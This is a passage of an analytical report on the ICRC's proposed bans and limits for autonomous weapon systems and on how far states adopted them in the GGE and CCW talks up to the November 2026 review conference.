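The limit on use near civilians might also rule out some defensive weapons. The ICRC counts as autonomous the "active protection" systems that shoot down munitions fired at a tank. Read literally, the limit would require a tank crew to switch theirs off when driving through an inhabited town. Air defences around a city raise a similar problem. The ICRC could answer that the limit applies to the airspace, from which an army can exclude civilian aircraft, but that would not help the tank crew. A treaty would need either an exception for defence against incoming munitions or a weaker rule about civilians.

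### Supervision and the choice of another weapon

Human supervision helps users fulfil their duty to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change. Almost all existing autonomous weapons have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it where appropriate, "to the maximum extent feasible". A weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. It must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that it stops working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. States had already agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them.

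At the GGE's last session, Singapore and Finland criticised an Irish proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. The ICRC largely avoids this problem by asking only for what is feasible.

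Finland also argued that an autonomous weapon could abort its own attack when it was too late for a person to do so. That might save lives, but the ICRC does not accept that such technical features are enough to meet the user's duty to take precautions. The United States proposed a more damaging change, which would require self-neutralisation, too, only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC relies on self-neutralisation or self-destruction when supervision is not feasible, so under the American wording some weapons might have neither supervision nor a way to disable themselves.

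The duty to take precautions also affects the choice of weapon. An attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the autonomous weapon made it impossible, if another weapon would have allowed it. The ICRC's examples are a weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to intervene and one that makes it impossible to warn civilians. If a non-autonomous weapon would reduce the harm by allowing intervention or a warning, the law may require the attacker to use it instead. In a choice between autonomous weapons, the law may require the one that the user can deactivate quickly. The duty can also favour an autonomous weapon, as in the command-centre example from *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*.

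### From examples to firm demands

In 2021, the ICRC introduced two of the limits with the words "such as", which made them examples. Confining the weapons to objects that are military by nature was one way to limit targets, and using them only where civilians are absent was one way to limit the situations of use. States could choose other ways, though the ICRC's later texts left them less choice.

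| Limit | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits "such as" military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on time, location and number of strikes | Limits on all three, including number of strikes |
| Civilians | Limits "such as" the absence of civilians | Avoid concentrations of civilians | No civilians or civilian objects present |
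| Supervision | Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation | As in 2024 |

The limit on using these weapons near civilians did not become steadily stricter. The ICRC based its 2024 wording on existing treaties, including the CCW protocol on incendiary weapons. That wording might have allowed an attack on a road with a little civilian traffic, which the 2025 wording would prohibit.

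In August 2026, the ICRC proposed two substantive additions to the GGE's draft report. One was the ban on anti-personnel weapons in paragraph 35 bis. The other, paragraph 36(b) bis, would restrict the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC justified this restriction with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. Neither addition required the absence of civilians.

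The ICRC presented this as restoring a limit that had dropped out of the draft. But the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) referred only to "military objects", which is looser. Someone could argue that the bus was a military object while it carried the soldiers, and the ICRC's wording excludes that argument.

Paragraph 36(b) bis would join a list of measures for ensuring human judgement and control. The ICRC told the GGE that all the measures on the list are required, although their details will vary. Israel reads them as practical tools for use where appropriate. If that reading prevailed, the ICRC could get its wording adopted without securing a firm limit on targets.

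### Why a treaty could leave out "human control"

In its 2024 submission, the ICRC treats human control as the principle behind all these limits, yet accepts a treaty that does not name it as a requirement. The ICRC reasons that IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself at every stage. Users can do much of this before activation by choosing the target profile, the area and the time. A treaty that requires them to do this secures a good deal of human control, whether or not it uses the term.

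Leaving the phrase out might also make agreement easier. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel feared that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous control while the weapon operates, and Australia said that control is a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal obligation. But a list of limits written for today's weapons may not suit later ones, which a general requirement would still cover.

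The ICRC still supports the general requirement. In August 2026, it asked states to keep the provision on human judgement and control in the draft, and in an appeal on 18 November it urged them to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

### Precision, jamming and the military cost

Some supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be more precise than weapons that a person aims or controls remotely, and therefore expect their use to comply better with IHL. If these supporters are right, strict limits could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC replied in 2021 that autonomous weapons make targeting less precise, because the user knows less about the eventual target.

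"Precision" can mean hitting the intended point or choosing the right object. Machines clearly help with hitting the point, but armies would keep that benefit because a missile that stays locked on to a truck a person has picked out is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The dispute is about choosing the object. The ICRC is right to compare people who choose the specific target with people who do not, but the comparison does not necessarily support its conclusion. A weapon that recognises tanks might kill fewer civilians than unguided shells fired at a crossroads, but more than a drone whose operator has a clear view. Whether it reduces civilian deaths depends on what the commander would otherwise have used, and the ICRC offers no measurements.

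The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026) adds that promoters of new weapons often promise greater precision, but that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust such promises, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular, because the devastation also depends on how many strikes an army carries out and how much civilian harm it is prepared to cause.

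Supporters have a better case where the enemy jams communications. A remotely controlled drone needs a link to its operator, who cannot choose anything once the enemy cuts it. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, notes that autonomous weapons could in theory also go where it is too dangerous to send soldiers. They might also make up for shortages of front-line troops, and if they are cheap, an army can afford to lose them.

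The ICRC's limits would preserve some of these advantages. A weapon that lost contact with its operator could keep attacking tanks in an area without civilians until its time limit expired, provided it then destroyed or neutralised itself. The 2024 submission also suggests that the restrictions need not apply when an operator uses a weapon capable of autonomy non-autonomously, so an army could use the same drone in a town as long as an operator chose the targets.

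The drawbacks of the 2025 limits would be greatest in a town where jamming cut operators off from their weapons. An army could not use autonomous weapons there while civilians remained. It would have to send in soldiers, use artillery or leave the target alone, and artillery might be worse for the inhabitants. But nobody could call off a drone that had lost contact if a family came out of a cellar beside its target. Whether the limits would save lives there depends largely on how often the army would use artillery instead.

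## How far have states taken up the recommendations?

By the end of November 2026, no treaty contained the ICRC's two bans or its limits on other autonomous weapons. Just over half of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft from its Group of Governmental Experts, but the convention works by consensus, and a few military powers did not want binding rules.

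### Appeals and votes

The ICRC's supporters nearly got a negotiating mandate within seven months of the recommendations. In December 2021, a draft GGE report proposed that the group should "negotiate an instrument" the following year. A small number of states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia, used the consensus rule to block the proposal on the last day, according to *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. The review conference that followed only extended the discussions.

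Supporters then increased pressure outside the CCW. In October 2022, Austria delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty of prohibitions and regulations. The ICRC welcomed this step as a sign of momentum.

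On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for a treaty. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes their request that states conclude negotiations by 2026.

In December 2023, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Austria and 43 co-sponsors had tabled it. The ICRC noted that 164 states supported the resolution, which was the count in the First Committee that autumn. The Assembly's members vote again in plenary, where attendance differs. Later resolutions received 166 plenary votes in 2024 and 164 in 2025.

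These majorities are weak evidence of support for the ICRC's recommendations. The 2023 resolution stressed the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, which a government could endorse without wanting a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the one in 2025.

Statements about negotiations are a better measure. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a joint statement by 42 states as a highlight of the GGE's September 2025 session. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties, or just over half. But the text did not include a ban on targeting people, so states that were ready to negotiate on it were not necessarily endorsing that ban.

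Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. In 2023 they had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but this time they wrote that negotiations "must begin now", according to the ICRC. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that they said their concerns had not changed but the risks had intensified.

### What the GGE agreed

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, introduced the rolling text in 2024 to give the group something specific to negotiate over. By July 2026 it had become a draft report that included some of what the ICRC wanted. The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This prohibition is close to the first ban the ICRC recommended, but it covered use and not development. The draft also required human judgement and control,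 with specific measures for exercising them, and called for the weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable.

The draft did not include the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it dropped the limit on targets that was in the May and December 2025 versions. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers had already asked for the ban in January. The ICRC wanted both provisions included, but said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations without them and urged states to preserve the rest.

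States did not keep all of the ICRC's recommendations in the GGE's final report, which was adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 after last-minute changes that Austria blamed on a few delegations. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the ICRC said that the final text had retained neither a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons nor one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Brazil regretted the loss of the prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited, which it regards as part of existing IHL.

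A weaker form of the idea survived in the report. In den Bosch said that its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. That requirement might help a military lawyer who wants to reject an opaque system, but it is not a ban. Human Rights Watch (2026), an advocacy organisation, reports that the final version also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to the design and development of the weapons, and to ethical considerations. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

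The requirement of human control and judgement remained, but with less detail. Norway said the report listed only some of the relevant measures. Among those missing was a requirement that a person authorise any material change to the weapon's mission or targets. There is also no sign that the limit on targets to military objectives by nature was restored. The ICRC complained that the report recalls general rules of IHL instead of giving specific operational guidance to those who develop and use the weapons, and called this "a missed opportunity".

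After years of failing to do so, the group agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. On the last day, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood it. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. A weapon that attacks a particular enemy formation may fall outside the description if personnel identified that formation themselves, but a weapon falls inside it if they specified only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to attack. This is close to the ICRC's test of whether a person chooses the specific target. However, a "formation" is less specific than a single vehicle, so a commander might describe a large and scattered force as one formation to avoid the rules.

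States disagreed about whether the report follows the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it does, because it contains both prohibitions and regulations. Cuba said the approach was missing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a prohibition. If the first tier covers only weapons that cannot comply with IHL, it contains prohibitions but bans nothing that was lawful before. The ICRC wanted its first tier to include at least one new ban.

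### The case against new law

Russia made the plainest case against a treaty at the September meeting. It said that IHL already applies fully to these weapons, that nobody had given convincing arguments for extra restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. It agreed that humans must control them but wanted each state to decide how.

National weapons reviews are an important part of this case. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances before they adopt it. A reviewer can examine a particular sensor, its test results and its intended use, while diplomats can only write general rules for weapons that may not exist yet. A treaty might also ban a technology that later turns out to save civilians.

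The United States has long relied on its own standards. A Department of Defense directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2023 the country also launched a political declaration that encourages legal reviews, testing and training for military artificial intelligence. At the September meeting, the United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they implement IHL. Governments can adopt and revise such standards quickly, and some that would refuse a treaty may accept them.

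India warned against impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology, and pointed out that states face different security conditions. Singapore said a binding treaty might be the "gold standard" but would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. The recent history of the Mine Ban Convention supports this view. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and early 2026, largely because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

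The ICRC replies that states interpret existing law differently, a point it also made in its 2023 appeal with the UN. National reviews do not solve this problem, since each reviewer uses their own government's interpretation. In June 2026 the ICRC added that common rules would help weapons developers avoid costly redesigns and legal risks.

Türkiye opposes a treaty, but one of its statements is good evidence for this reply. Before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said that the word "must" in the text reflected only obligations that each state already had. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not accept that the provisions reflected settled customary law. The ICRC regards most of the protocol's rules on attacks as customary and therefore binding on Türkiye too. Two states could therefore agree that "existing law is enough" and still disagree about what it requires.

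The difficulty of getting states to adopt the ban on unpredictable weapons also suggests that they disagree about what IHL already prohibits. If they all agreed that it prohibits using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, restating the rule should have been easy. Some states may have accepted the rule but feared that the new wording would extend it, but that would also show disagreement about what the rule covers.

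This argument only partly supports a treaty. Disagreement about the law is a reason to clarify it, but states could do some of that through agreed, non-binding guidance. The ICRC's other reason for a treaty is its ethical objection to weapons that target people. A national reviewer who faithfully applies IHL could still approve such a weapon, and clarifying IHL would not necessarily change that. States would have to decide that they want a new prohibition, and opponents of a treaty say they do not want one.

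Singapore's objection is harder to answer, because a treaty among states that have no autonomous weapons would do little for people under attack from states that do. But keeping the major powers in the talks lets each of them veto the rules.

### The November 2026 review conference

Before the review conference in Geneva, Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had set out options for the next steps in a joint paper. One option was simply to continue the GGE's existing mandate, which Brazil and Ireland rejected. Brazil had also read out a statement for 47 states in favour of using the group's report as the basis for negotiations, and Algeria had delivered a similar one for the African parties.

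Supporters of negotiations differed on the kind of instrument they wanted. Norway wanted a mandate that allowed both binding rules and practical guidelines, and Switzerland was open to a similar combination. France preferred a negotiating mandate but said it would work towards anything that could win consensus. The United States wanted more time for technical and legal work, probably over several years and with more meetings each year. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

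Panama doubted that another round of discussion was worth the cost, and suggested limiting it to five days if states could not agree on anything better. It also mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider an additional protocol. A single state could not block such a conference, though it might still be able to block the result.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Farge reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure,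 and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

At the conference, which ended on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. This goes a little further than the GGE's previous task of formulating elements of an instrument. It also gives opponents of a binding agreement two more years to insist on a voluntary code.

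The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. In June it had asked states to strengthen the rolling text and use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol, but they did neither. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

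*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) uses a dataset and text analysis of the negotiations to offer an explanation for the slow progress. When a decision requires consensus, states would normally make concessions and their positions would converge. In these talks, several great powers have consistently opposed new rules, and weaker states have formed coalitions to increase their influence. Geith finds that these two factors together hinder the usual convergence. If so, a larger majority in favour of a treaty will not by itself produce one in the CCW.

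### The ICRC's influence

Some states openly rely on the ICRC. At the September meeting, Austria, Panama and Cuba cited the appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric in support of a treaty, and Panama said the treaty's prohibitions and regulations should be in line with the appeal. This is good evidence that the ICRC has given these governments a useful authority to cite, but weaker evidence that it changed their positions.

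In 2018, for example, Austria and Brazil, together with Chile, proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, three years before the ICRC recommended one. The ICRC's 2021 position therefore had little effect on Austria and Brazil's support in 2026, though its earlier warnings may have influenced them.

The two-tier approach has other sources. In 2019, Stop Killer Robots published elements for a treaty that combined prohibitions with positive obligations to keep other weapons under meaningful human control, and Article 36 argued that year for a ban on targeting people. The law on mines already had a similar structure. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed their own version to the GGE. It would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. Its first tier is much narrower than the ICRC's,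 because a commander can keep a weapon within a chain of command and still use it to kill people.

Similar wording can also be a misleading sign of the ICRC's influence. The GGE's description of autonomous weapons resembles the ICRC's definition, and Stop Killer Robots saw broad alignment between an early draft and the ICRC's proposed scope. The ICRC may have helped to spread this definition, but the 2012 American directive used much the same one before the ICRC did.

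The proposal to limit targets to military objectives by nature is a better sign of the ICRC's influence. It appeared in the rolling text of May 2025, the year after the ICRC had made it a firm demand. This timing is consistent with the chair or some delegations having taken it from the ICRC, although they could also have drawn on existing military practice. The limit was no longer in the text by July 2026. The ICRC has had the most difficulty getting its most distinctive proposals, this limit and the ban on targeting people, into an agreed text. States most readily accepted the proposals that many of them already favoured.
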